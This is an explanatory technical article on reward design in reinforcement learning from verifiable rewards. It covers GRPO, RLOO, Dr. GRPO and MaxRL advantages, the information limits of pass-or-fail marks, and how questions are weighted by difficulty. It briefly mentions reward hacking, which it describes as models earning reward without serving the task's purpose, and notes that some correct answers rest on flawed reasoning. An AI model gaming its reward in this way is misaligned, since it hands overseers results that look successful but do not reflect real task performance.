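# Reward design beyond right-or-wrong marks in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards

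## How a model learns from automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a question several times, a program marks each attempt, and training then makes attempts like the correct ones more likely. Developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and logic problems.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a form of post-training, which turns a model trained to predict text into one that is useful for particular tasks. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's handbook, Verma (2026) divides post-training into three kinds. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example answers. Preference tuning trains it to produce answers that a learned judge scores highly. RLVR replaces the judge with a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match check.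 In their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) argue that where correctness is a matter of fact, a check against the facts is a stronger training signal than a model of human opinion. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented family of models whose last training stage was RLVR.

### The training loop

One round of training runs as follows.

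1. The trainer draws a question from a dataset.
2. The policy writes G separate responses to it. "Policy" is the usual word for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses. Sampling is random, so the responses differ. Together they form a group.
3. A program called the verifier checks each response.
4. Each response earns a reward, usually 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. This is a binary reward.
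5. The training algorithm compares the rewards within the group and gives each response an advantage. A positive advantage means "make this more likely", a negative one "make this less likely", and the size sets how strongly.
6. An optimiser changes the model's parameters accordingly, and the next round starts from the changed policy.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the best-known run of this kind, which produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, or 512 responses in total, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. A response could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and this limit later doubled. Most of what the model wrote in training was therefore long attempts, each of which received only a very short mark at the end.

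### What the verifier checks

In mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with a reference answer. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics questions, ranging from regional contests to international olympiads, whose answers were numbers, expressions or equations. The model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, so that the program could find it. A match received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. The program checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through bad reasoning still receives 1.

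For code, the verifier runs the program. DeepSeek used 17,000 competition problems with hidden test cases for correctness and speed, and 8,000 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, in which the repaired code had to pass all the unit tests. For multiple-choice science questions, the verifier only has to compare letters. For structured output, such as a data record in a fixed format, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) mentions parsers and schemas. A parser tests whether the text follows the format's grammar, and a schema lists the fields and types of value the text must contain.

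Automatic checking needs reference answers and tests, and Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Belief Misleads* that these are often expensive to obtain. The marks can also be wrong, because a program that passes every test may still have a bug, as *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) acknowledges.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training combined an accuracy reward for a correct answer with a format reward for enclosing the reasoning between a pair of tags, which kept it separate from the answer. The two rewards were added with equal weight, so the total was not strictly binary. The trainers used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen that such models are prone to reward hacking (earning reward without serving the task's purpose) in large-scale training. Some later recipes are simpler. For example, *Reasoning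 Curriculum* (2025) rewards only correctness, on the grounds that format rewards can hinder exploration.

### From a mark to a change in the model

A mark of 1 or 0 contains no instruction about which of a model's billions of parameters to change. The policy gradient supplies one:

∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the average reward the policy earns, x is the question, y is a response, r(x, y) is its reward, and π(y | x) is the probability the policy gives that response. ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest, and E is an average over responses sampled from the policy. The formula multiplies the change that would make each response more likely by that response's reward, then averages the results.

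The logarithm lets the trainer estimate the gradient of the average reward from a handful of responses. The average reward is a sum over all possible responses, each weighted by its probability, and there are too many to list. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the sum can be written as an average over responses sampled from the model. The calculation never needs a gradient of the verifier, so the verifier can be any program that returns a number.

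With binary rewards, J for a single question is the success probability p, the chance that one response from the current policy is correct.

Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the noise is worse when rewards are 0 or 1 than when they are close together. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, the reward expected on that question, from each reward. Suppose the policy solves a question nine times in ten. Without a baseline, each correct response contributes to the parameter update with weight 1 and each failure contributes nothing. With a baseline of 0.9, a correct response has weight 0.1 and a failure has weight −0.9.

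Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1, so a term that is the same for every response cancels out on average. The baseline may depend on the question but not on the response being scored.

One way to meet that condition is to compare each response with the others in its group, as REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) does. RLOO builds on REINFORCE, the classic policy-gradient algorithm. The baseline for response i is the average reward of the other G − 1 responses, and the advantage is the response's own reward minus that baseline. The baseline is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected reward on the question, but it requires sampling several responses each time. *Back to Basics* (2024) applied RLOO to language models and credits the estimator to 2019 work by Kool and colleagues.

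### GRPO's advantage

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek-R1, also compares a response with its group. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group, including the response itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, μ is the mean of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards differ from one another.

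If two responses in a group of eight are correct, then G = 8, k = 2, and the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation for binary rewards is √(k(G − k))/G, here √12/8, or about 0.433. A correct response gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

| Response | Reward | Reward minus group mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (2 of 8) | 1 | +0.75 | +0.86 | +1.73 |
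| Wrong (6 of 8) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.29 | −0.58 |

In each of the last three columns, a correct response weighs three times as much as a wrong one, but there are three times as many wrong ones, so the upward and downward pushes balance. These columns differ only in scale. Bay and Yearick prove that subtracting the group mean always gives the RLOO advantage times (G − 1)/G, which is 7/8 here. That factor is the same for every question, so a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. The factor 1/σ, however, varies with the number of correct responses, so it changes how much each question counts relative to the others.

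Some libraries compute the standard deviation by dividing by G − 1 instead of the G in the formula above, which changes the two advantages to +1.62 and −0.54. Implementations also add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero when all eight rewards are equal. In that case, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

All tokens of a response share its advantage. If the first 2,000 tokens of a correct 5,000-token response are a false start, they get +1.73 like the rest. A wrong response whose only error is in the last line gets −0.58 on every token. Averaged over many samples, steps that tend to lead to correct answers still get a higher advantage, but the advantages from a single group don't distinguish good steps from bad ones in the same response.

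### Keeping the steps small

Generating responses is slow, so trainers often make several updates from one batch. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the responses. GRPO corrects for the difference with a ratio ρ, the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. The quantity to maximise, for each token, is

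min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) − β · KL

averaged over the tokens of a response and then over the group.

The clip function in the first term limits ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, and the minimum makes this matter in only two cases. When a response has positive advantage, the term becomes flat and stops raising a token's probability once that probability exceeds 1 + ε times its old value. When the advantage is negative, the term stops lowering the probability once it falls below 1 − ε times its old value. With ε = 0.2, the term stops raising a token that started at a probability of 0.50 once it passes 0.60, and stops lowering it below 0.40. Clipping does not pull the probability back, however, and updates to other tokens can still move it further.

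The clip has no effect if a trainer makes only one update per batch, because the ratio is exactly 1 at the first update, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them into 16 smaller batches, so the ratio did change. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, it set ε to 10, which is very loose. A token could become eleven times as likely before the clip acted, and the lower limit could never apply because it was negative. DeepSeek reported that lower values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while higher ones risked instability.

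The second term is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares the policy with a reference model, typically a frozen copy from before training. The penalty is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy drifts, and β sets its strength. DeepSeek used a β of only 0.001 for R1-Zero and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Many reasoning recipes, including *Reasoning Curriculum*, have since dropped the penalty to let the policy explore.

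### Where GRPO came from

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO before it was used with verifiers. It was designed as a more efficient form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the usual algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. That network is typically about as large as the policy, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train well when only the last token of a response receives a score. GRPO removes the value model and uses the average reward of the group as the baseline.

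*DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model rather than an automatic check to score 64 responses to each question. Part of its argument for comparing responses within a group was that reward models learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The starting point was a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. GRPO raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH benchmark. The combination of GRPO with rule-based rewards became famous a year later through *DeepSeek-R1*.

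The case for GRPO over PPO is less about accuracy than about avoiding extra tuning and a second network, the value model. In DeepSeek's own comparison on MATH, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the default value of λ, which sets how much PPO relies on its value model's predictions rather than the reward it observes. With λ set to 1, PPO relied on the observed reward and came close to GRPO.

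### Counting successes over several attempts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. This is an average pass@1, the chance that a single response is correct. More generally, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. (This k counts attempts, whereas the k in the GRPO example counted correct responses in a group.) For a question with success probability p, and independent samples,

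pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The success probability is unknown in practice, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a larger sample. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which used the measure for programming problems, drew n = 200 programs for each problem, counted the number c that passed the unit tests, and computed an unbiased estimate:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the share of k-response selections that contain no correct response. For the group of eight with two correct responses, pass@1 is 25%. For pass@4, 15 of the 70 possible selections contain only wrong responses, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 79%.

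The choice of k can make a model look much more or less capable. If a policy solves a question once in twenty attempts on average, its pass@1 on that question is 5% and its pass@64 is about 96%.

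## What pass-or-fail marks say about a group of answers, and what they leave out

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of eight responses that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote to one geometry question during training. A wooden cube measures three metres on each side. Three square tunnels, each one metre wide, run through its centre, one between each pair of opposite faces. The task is to find the surface area of what remains.

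The correct answer is 72 square metres. The outside surface was originally 54 square metres, and the six tunnel openings each remove one, leaving 48. The three tunnels would have 12 square metres of wall each, or 36 in total, if they didn't cross. But they meet in the middle, where there are no walls, so they have 12 less and add only 24. Two of the eight responses subtracted this 12 and got 72. The other six added the full 36 to 48 and got 84.

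The verifier turns this group into two 1s and six 0s. GRPO would give each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, the same numbers as in the earlier example with k = 2 and G = 8. (The run itself used leave-one-out advantages, which differ only in scale.)

### What one update does with the marks

Write sᵢ for the score of response i, the gradient ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), which points towards making that response more likely. One GRPO step on a question moves the parameters along the average of these scores, each multiplied by its advantage:

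g = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ sᵢ

Bay and Yearick prove that for binary rewards this sum reduces to

g = σ (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ = √(k(G − k))/G

Here s̄₊ is the average score of the k correct responses, s̄₋ is the average score of the G − k wrong ones, and σ is the group's standard deviation. The formula applies to any group with at least one correct and one wrong response. If all the marks in a group are equal, g is zero.

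The proof takes four steps.

1. The mean reward is k/G, so every correct response has the advantage (1 − k/G)/σ = (G − k)/(Gσ), and every wrong one has −k/(Gσ).
2. The scores of the correct responses add up to k s̄₊, and those of the wrong ones to (G − k) s̄₋.
3. Putting both into the sum gives g = [k(G − k)/(G²σ)] (s̄₊ − s̄₋).
4. For binary rewards σ² = k(G − k)/G², so the factor in square brackets is σ²/σ = σ.

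For the cube question, the step is 0.433 times the difference between the average scores of the two responses that answered 72 and the six that answered 84. The table gives this multiplier for other splits of a group of eight. Its last column is a measure of information, explained below.

| Correct responses | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Multiplier σ | Bits per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
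| 0 of 8 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.331 | 0.54 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.433 | 0.81 |
| 3 of 8 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.484 | 0.95 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | 1.00 |

Beyond four, the multiplier and the bits fall again in the same way. Because σ differs between questions, it also affects the quantity that training as a whole maximises.

Bay and Yearick describe σ as exactly the size of the update, which is true in their one-parameter model because the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ always equals 1 there. In a language model, the length of this difference depends on what the responses contain, and the size of the update is σ times that length. Zhu and colleagues qualify their own argument for even splits in the same way, noting that the marks set the strength of the reward signal but the gradient also depends on the text.

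The identity assumes an on-policy step, in which the policy has not changed since it generated the responses. It also leaves out clipping, which has no effect on the first update, and the KL penalty, which separately moves the policy towards the reference model. When a trainer makes 16 updates from one batch, as DeepSeek did, the identity is exact for the reward part of the first update and approximate for that of the other 15.

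Within these limits, a response affects the step only through its score and whether it is correct. All correct responses to a question have one weight, and all wrong ones have another.

Equal weight per response does not always mean equal weight per token. The original GRPO formula divides each response's contribution by its length, so each token of a 4,000-token correct response gets a quarter of the weight of a token in a 1,000-token correct response. The identity still holds if sᵢ stands for the average token gradient instead of the sum. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common variant that divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives tokens equal weight whenever their responses have the same mark.

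### At most one bit per mark

Information theory measures in bits how much an observation reduces uncertainty. The outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. For a mark that is 1 with probability p, the average is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit of information on average, when the probability p of passing is 0.5. At p = 0.05, a pass carries 4.32 bits and a fail only 0.07, so the average is 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07, or about 0.29 bits. Eight independent marks on one question therefore carry at most 8 bits at p = 0.5 and about 2.3 bits at p = 0.05.

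The mark's entropy limits how much it can reveal about any property of the response, such as the line where it went wrong. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, use this limit to argue for feedback in words. They call it a bottleneck of scalar (single-number) rewards, but the one-bit limit applies only to binary rewards. A graded reward with five equally likely values would hold 2.3 bits.

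### Does so little information make learning poor?

The argument that pass-or-fail marks carry little information rests on a comparison with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict every token of a text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. At that rate, 5,000 tokens of pretraining text provide about 15,000 bits, while a pass-or-fail mark on a sampled response of the same length provides at most one.

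The essay *bits per sample*, on Dwarkesh Patel's website, adds that the gap between being told the answer and getting a pass-or-fail mark is widest when the model is weak. Suppose the right answer is a single token to which the model gives a probability p of 1 in 100,000. Being told the answer gives the model −log₂ p, or 16.6, bits of information. A mark on one guess gives it 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certainly wrong and a fail rules out only one token.

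Each pass-or-fail mark carries at most one bit, but successful training runs have needed surprisingly few bits. The marks behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME held at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* makes the same count for a smaller run on the MATH dataset, where about 10,000 problems with 32 responses each gave at most 320,000 bits. The company predicted from this that reinforcement learning should need few trainable parameters, and tested the prediction with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model and trains small added matrices. Even the smallest standard version, with about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as training the whole model.

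Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further and trained only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in all, which control fixed random changes to a 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO with exact-match marks raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while supervised training of the same parameters reached 83%. Part of the GRPO gain may come from the prompt or the answer format, because in another of their set-ups the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training and 91.8% after it. Training 13 parameters still raised the average over six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%.

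A few bits can improve the model a lot because it already has most of the abilities it needs. On the cube question, it sometimes subtracted the overlap and sometimes forgot to. A mark that favours the responses with the subtraction only has to make the model subtract more often, not teach it geometry. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that most of the bits in pretraining concern details irrelevant to the task, whereas every bit of a correctness mark concerns success. *bits per sample* also grants that these bits are unusually valuable.

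The bound limits the information the reward adds, not the information in the sampled text. Morris and colleagues hold that responses without rewards have no useful signal for improving performance. But once a mark has identified a correct response, a model can learn more from its text than it does under GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) showed this on science questions and tool use with no feedback beyond the marks. The researchers put a successful response into the model's prompt and had the model rescore each token of a failed attempt. Training then lowered the probability of tokens that the model now rated less likely and raised the probability of those it rated more likely. Average accuracy reached 70.2%, against 66.6% for a well-tuned GRPO baseline, though GRPO did better on biology with both of the models they trained. Much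 of the loss in GRPO seems to come from giving every token in a response the same weight, not only from the small number of bits in the marks.

The pessimistic argument is strongest for questions the policy almost never solves. Even *Inefficiency*, which defends reinforcement learning, accepts that a model could not learn language from scratch this way and must start reasonably close to success. Gradient noise also supports the argument. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) considers updates that multiply each score by a 0-or-1 reward, without a baseline. In any direction, the average contribution divided by its root-mean-square size is at most √p. This limit is 0.71 at p = 0.5 but only 0.22 at p = 0.05. By this bound, an update at p = 0.05 can need 19 times as many samples as one at p = 0.5 for the same relative precision.

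### What the marks omit

Pass-or-fail marks don't record how close a wrong answer came. Zhu and colleagues restarted the model from a long opening stretch of one of the correct cube responses and sampled eight continuations. Four gave the correct answer of 72, three answered 78 and one answered 84. The responses that reached 78 had noticed that the tunnels overlap but subtracted 6 square metres instead of 12. Under GRPO, each of them would get an advantage of −1, the same as the response that ignored the overlap and answered 84. Here the numerical distance reflects understanding, but it doesn't always, since a confused response could reach 73.

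A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show **where a response went wrong**. In the first group, the responses that answered 84 correctly found the 48 square metres outside and the area of each tunnel. They failed only when they added the tunnels together, yet every token in them got an advantage of −0.58. Comparing responses within the group partly corrects this. If all eight responses contained the same correct step in the same words and context, its two positive and six negative contributions would cancel, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Real responses differ in wording and in what comes before each step, so the contributions cancel only partly.

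Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, measured how often a final mark fails to reflect the quality of the reasoning before it. They took responses from two 30-billion-parameter models, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish it again several times. A substantial fraction of the wrong responses could still have reached the right answer from that point. Training made the good steps in these responses less likely along with the bad ones.

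Pass-or-fail marks don't show whether the reasoning behind a correct answer was sound. A response that guessed 72 would earn the same +1.73 as one that worked out the overlap. Ding and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter model to check correct responses from three other models for invalid steps, and it found them in 20% to 40% of those responses. When they trained one of the three with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose, but the flawed share of its correct responses stayed near 30%. These figures depend on the judge, and several of the judges they tested were too quick to flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions. Rewarding correct responses with flawed reasoning isn't always a mistake, since these responses sped up the model's progress early in training, when it could seldom produce a fully sound solution.

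Qian and colleagues tested correct responses without a judge, by restarting generation partway through them. On hard problems, continuations from short correct responses passed only 74% of the time on average, so a mark of 1 overstates how reliably the reasoning leads to the answer. Their conclusion that most of the tokens rewarded in such responses are of low quality is too strong. If the policy usually solves a problem 20% of the time, an opening that leads to success 74% of the time is well worth reinforcing.

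Pass-or-fail marks leave out how rare a correct response's approach was. Another way to solve the cube question is to divide the cube into 27 small cubes, of which the tunnels remove seven. The 8 corner cubes have three exposed faces each and the 12 edge cubes have four each, which makes 24 + 48 = 72. If one of the two correct responses had used this method, it would still have received +1.73, however rarely the policy found that method.

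Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, point out that a policy that always gives one correct solution earns the same average reward as a policy that spreads its probability over many correct solutions. They argue that sampling then favours the more common approach, because it appears more often and each appearance reinforces it by the same amount. In their analysis, if y₁ is more common than y₂ and both are correct, one update is expected to increase the log of their probability ratio by an amount proportional to π(y₁) − π(y₂). An approach with a probability of 1% appears in only 8% of groups of eight and gets no direct reinforcement in the rest. Lochab and colleagues confirmed the mechanism in a toy model with three correct outputs, where even a policy that started with equal probabilities drifted towards one arbitrary output. In a language model, different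 solutions share parameters, so reinforcing one may also help another, and the drift may be less clear-cut.

Pass-or-fail marks leave out how confident the model was. One response might present the wrong answer, 84, as certain, and another might add that it could have counted some area twice, but both get −0.58. A confident 72 and a hesitant 72, both correct, get +1.73. The marks also ignore the probability that the policy gives to an answer. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) analyzes the extreme case, in which a policy always gives the same wrong answer. The reward and the gradient are then both zero, so nothing in the reward moves the policy away from that answer. If there is still a small chance of a correct response, the gradient is not exactly zero, but the trainer has to sample one of those rare responses before the marks can help.

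## How the advantage formula weights easy and hard questions

All the questions in a training set share the same model parameters, so an update that helps with one question may do little for another, or even set it back. How much each question counts in these trade-offs depends on the advantage formula. With binary rewards, several well-known formulas differ, on average, only in a weight w(p):

average update from a question = w(p) · ∇p

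Here p is the policy's success probability on the question, and ∇p is its gradient. If w(p) is 1 everywhere, a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every question. If w(p) is 4 at p = 0.05 and 2 at p = 0.5, a one-point gain on the harder question counts twice as much.

### From formulas to weights

Davis and Recht (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that several popular methods maximise the average over questions of an increasing function h(p), where p is the probability of a correct answer. By the chain rule, the gradient of h(p) is h′(p) · ∇p, so each question's ∇p is weighted by the slope of h. Each method's slope can be derived from its policy gradient, because the average of r · s is ∇p and the average of s is zero, where r is a response's reward and s is its score (the gradient of its log-probability).

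Subtracting the mean reward, which is close to the success probability p in a large group, leaves the average update at ∇p. Each question therefore has a weight of 1, and training maximises the average success probability across questions.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which approaches √(p(1 − p)) as the group grows. This divisor is the same for every response to the question, so the average update becomes ∇p/√(p(1 − p)). The function with that slope is 2 arcsin √p:

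d/dp (2 arcsin √p) = 2 · 1/√(1 − p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

In *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) derived the same objective and recognised it as a variance-stabilising transform, a standard tool in statistics. The error in a success rate estimated from G attempts depends on p, but the error in its arcsine transform is about 1/√G for almost any p.

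Maximum likelihood, the usual objective in supervised learning, maximises log p, whose slope is 1/p. Its gradient, ∇p/p, is the average score (the gradient of a response's log-probability) over correct responses only. A trainer can therefore follow this gradient by sampling until some responses are correct, then training on those as example answers.

| Treatment of the rewards | Quantity maximised | Weight w(p) | p = 0.05 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.95 |
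|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation (GRPO) | 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Average over correct responses only (maximum likelihood) | log p | 1/p | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |

Only the ratios within a row matter, because adjusting the learning rate can cancel any factor common to the whole row. Under GRPO, a one-point gain in success rate at 5% or 95% counts 2.3 times as much as one at 50%. Under maximum likelihood, a one-point gain at 5% counts ten times as much as one at 50%, and a gain at 95% counts about half as much.

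These weights are consistent with the earlier result that GRPO's update is σ times the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses, and so tends to be largest for an even split, because ∇p itself shrinks at the extremes. It equals p(1 − p) times the same difference. With mean subtraction alone, the multiplier on the difference is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and only 0.0475 at p = 0.05. GRPO's multipliers are 0.50 and 0.22, so its multiplier is still larger for evenly split questions, but by a smaller ratio. Maximum likelihood has a multiplier of 1 − p, the only one of the three that is larger at p = 0.05 (0.95) than at p = 0.5 (0.50).

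Like the identity for a single group, these results hold for an on-policy step without clipping or the KL penalty. GRPO's weight also depends on group size, and Davis and Recht give an exact formula for any size. With eight responses, the weight is about 2.5 at p = 0.05 and 1.9 at p = 0.5. The harder question counts only 1.3 times as much as the easier one, rather than 2.3 times, mainly because most groups at p = 0.05 contain no correct response and so produce no update.

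The arcsine objective also affects where a trainer can put the KL penalty. Some implementations subtract the penalty from each reward before computing advantages. This is harmless if the objective is p, because the average of reward minus penalty equals the average reward minus the average penalty. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that under GRPO it changes the objective, because the penalty enters the group's mean and standard deviation. The paper adds the penalty after computing the advantage. Even then, w(p) multiplies the reward term but not the penalty, so the balance between the two differs from question to question.

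### Why Dr. GRPO drops the standard deviation

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called the uneven weighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and proposed a variant without it, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"). Dr. GRPO subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, which brings the weight back to 1. In a separate change, it stops dividing each response's contribution by its length.

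Verma defends the change by arguing that very easy and very hard questions get larger advantages than evenly split ones, "where the real information is". That is true only relative to mean subtraction alone. In any group with both correct and wrong responses, the root-mean-square of GRPO's advantages is exactly 1, regardless of how many responses are correct.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives another reason, that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. Binary rewards limit this danger. The smallest nonzero standard deviation in a group of eight is 0.33, and no advantage can exceed 2.65. Graded rewards have no such minimum, so a group whose rewards differ by only 0.01 would get advantages as large as those in a group with clear successes and failures.

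There is little direct evidence that removing the division helps. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) compared training with and without the division on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Removing it raised scores by 0.06 on average, and two earlier methods scored 0.66 and 0.67 on the same measure. But the task was to express uncertainty faithfully, not to solve mathematics problems.

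*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) uses "bias" to mean an estimation error that dividing by the standard deviation rescales but does not remove. A group of eight with any correct response has a mean reward of at least 0.125, even if the true success probability is 0.05. The group mean therefore makes a hard question look easier than it is, and a correct response gets too small an advantage. With that true probability, GRPO's advantage for a correct response would be 4.36, but the maximum in a group of eight is 2.65.

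### The weights on a real mix of questions

The effect of the choice of weight depends on how many easy and hard questions the training set contains. Bay and Yearick worked this out for Big-Math, a public collection of competition and textbook problems, using Llama-3.1-8B's success rate over 64 attempts at each of 215,608 problems. The model failed all 64 attempts on 4.0% of the problems and succeeded on all 64 for 7.2%.

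They then computed how much of the total gradient each range of difficulty would receive.

| Share of the gradient | Mean subtraction only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate below 10% or above 90%, large groups | 13.9% | 24.7% |
| Success rate from 40% to 60%, large groups | 22.8% | 17.5% |
| Success rate below 10% or above 90%, groups of eight | 14.3% | 17.0% |

In the large-group limit, GRPO nearly doubles the share of the extreme questions, but at the common group size of eight, their share rises by less than three percentage points. The extreme range also includes questions the model has almost mastered, so not all of the increase goes to hard questions. The calculation again assumes that the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong responses has the same length on every question.

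Bay and Yearick also simulated training without a language model. Each of 6,000 questions had its own single parameter, which set its success probability, with starting values drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the quarter of questions that were hardest at the start reached an average success probability of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO.

The simulation confirms that dividing by the standard deviation speeds up learning on hard questions. However, its questions share no parameters, so progress on one can't hurt performance on another, and that possible harm is the main reason to worry about weights. Some of the speedup may also come from step size. In any mixed group, GRPO's update is at least twice as large as Dr. GRPO's, so with equal learning rates GRPO would also learn faster on medium questions.

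### Dividing by the number of successes

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposed MaxRL, which brings training closer to the log p objective with a one-line change to the advantage. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward μ instead of its standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/μ

In a group of eight responses, MaxRL gives each correct response an advantage of +7 if only one is correct, +3 if two are correct, and +0.14 if seven are correct. Each wrong response gets −1 in all three cases. GRPO multiplies the difference in average scores between correct and wrong responses by 0.33 whether one or seven responses are correct. MaxRL's multiplier is 1 − k/G, where k is the number of correct responses and G is the group size, so it is 0.875 with one correct response and 0.125 with seven.

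The link to log p runs through pass@m (m here, because k already counts correct responses). The logarithm has the series

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^m is the probability that m attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@m. Taking gradients gives

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms matter most when p is small, because pass@m can then still rise a good deal. The gradient of pass@m is m(1 − p)^(m−1) · ∇p, so each term of the series adds (1 − p)^(m−1) to the weight. The first T terms add up to

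w(p) = (1 − (1 − p)^T)/p

This equals 1 at T = 1 and approaches 1/p as T grows.

The group size G determines where the series stops. The plain version averages the scores of the correct responses without subtracting a baseline. This average is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p when the group contains at least one correct response, and the update is zero otherwise. The expected update is therefore ∇ log p times the chance of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^G, which is the weight for T = G. The practical version subtracts a baseline and skips groups without a success, which lowers T to G − 1.

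Sampling more responses per question therefore changes what MaxRL maximises. At p = 0.05, its weight is about 6 with 8 responses, 11 with 16 and 20 with 128. GRPO's weight also changes, but levels off at 4.6. With mean subtraction alone, extra responses only make the estimate of ∇p less noisy.

### What the MaxRL experiments found

The first experiment used image classification, where the exact maximum-likelihood gradient is easy to compute. The researchers trained a standard network on ImageNet from random weights, so at first only about one guess in a thousand was correct. Mean subtraction alone made almost no progress. GRPO did better, and MaxRL approached the result of exact maximum-likelihood training with 1,024 or more guesses per image. These results confirm the theory, but in a much harder setting than that of a pretrained language model, which starts with a fair chance of answering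 many questions correctly.

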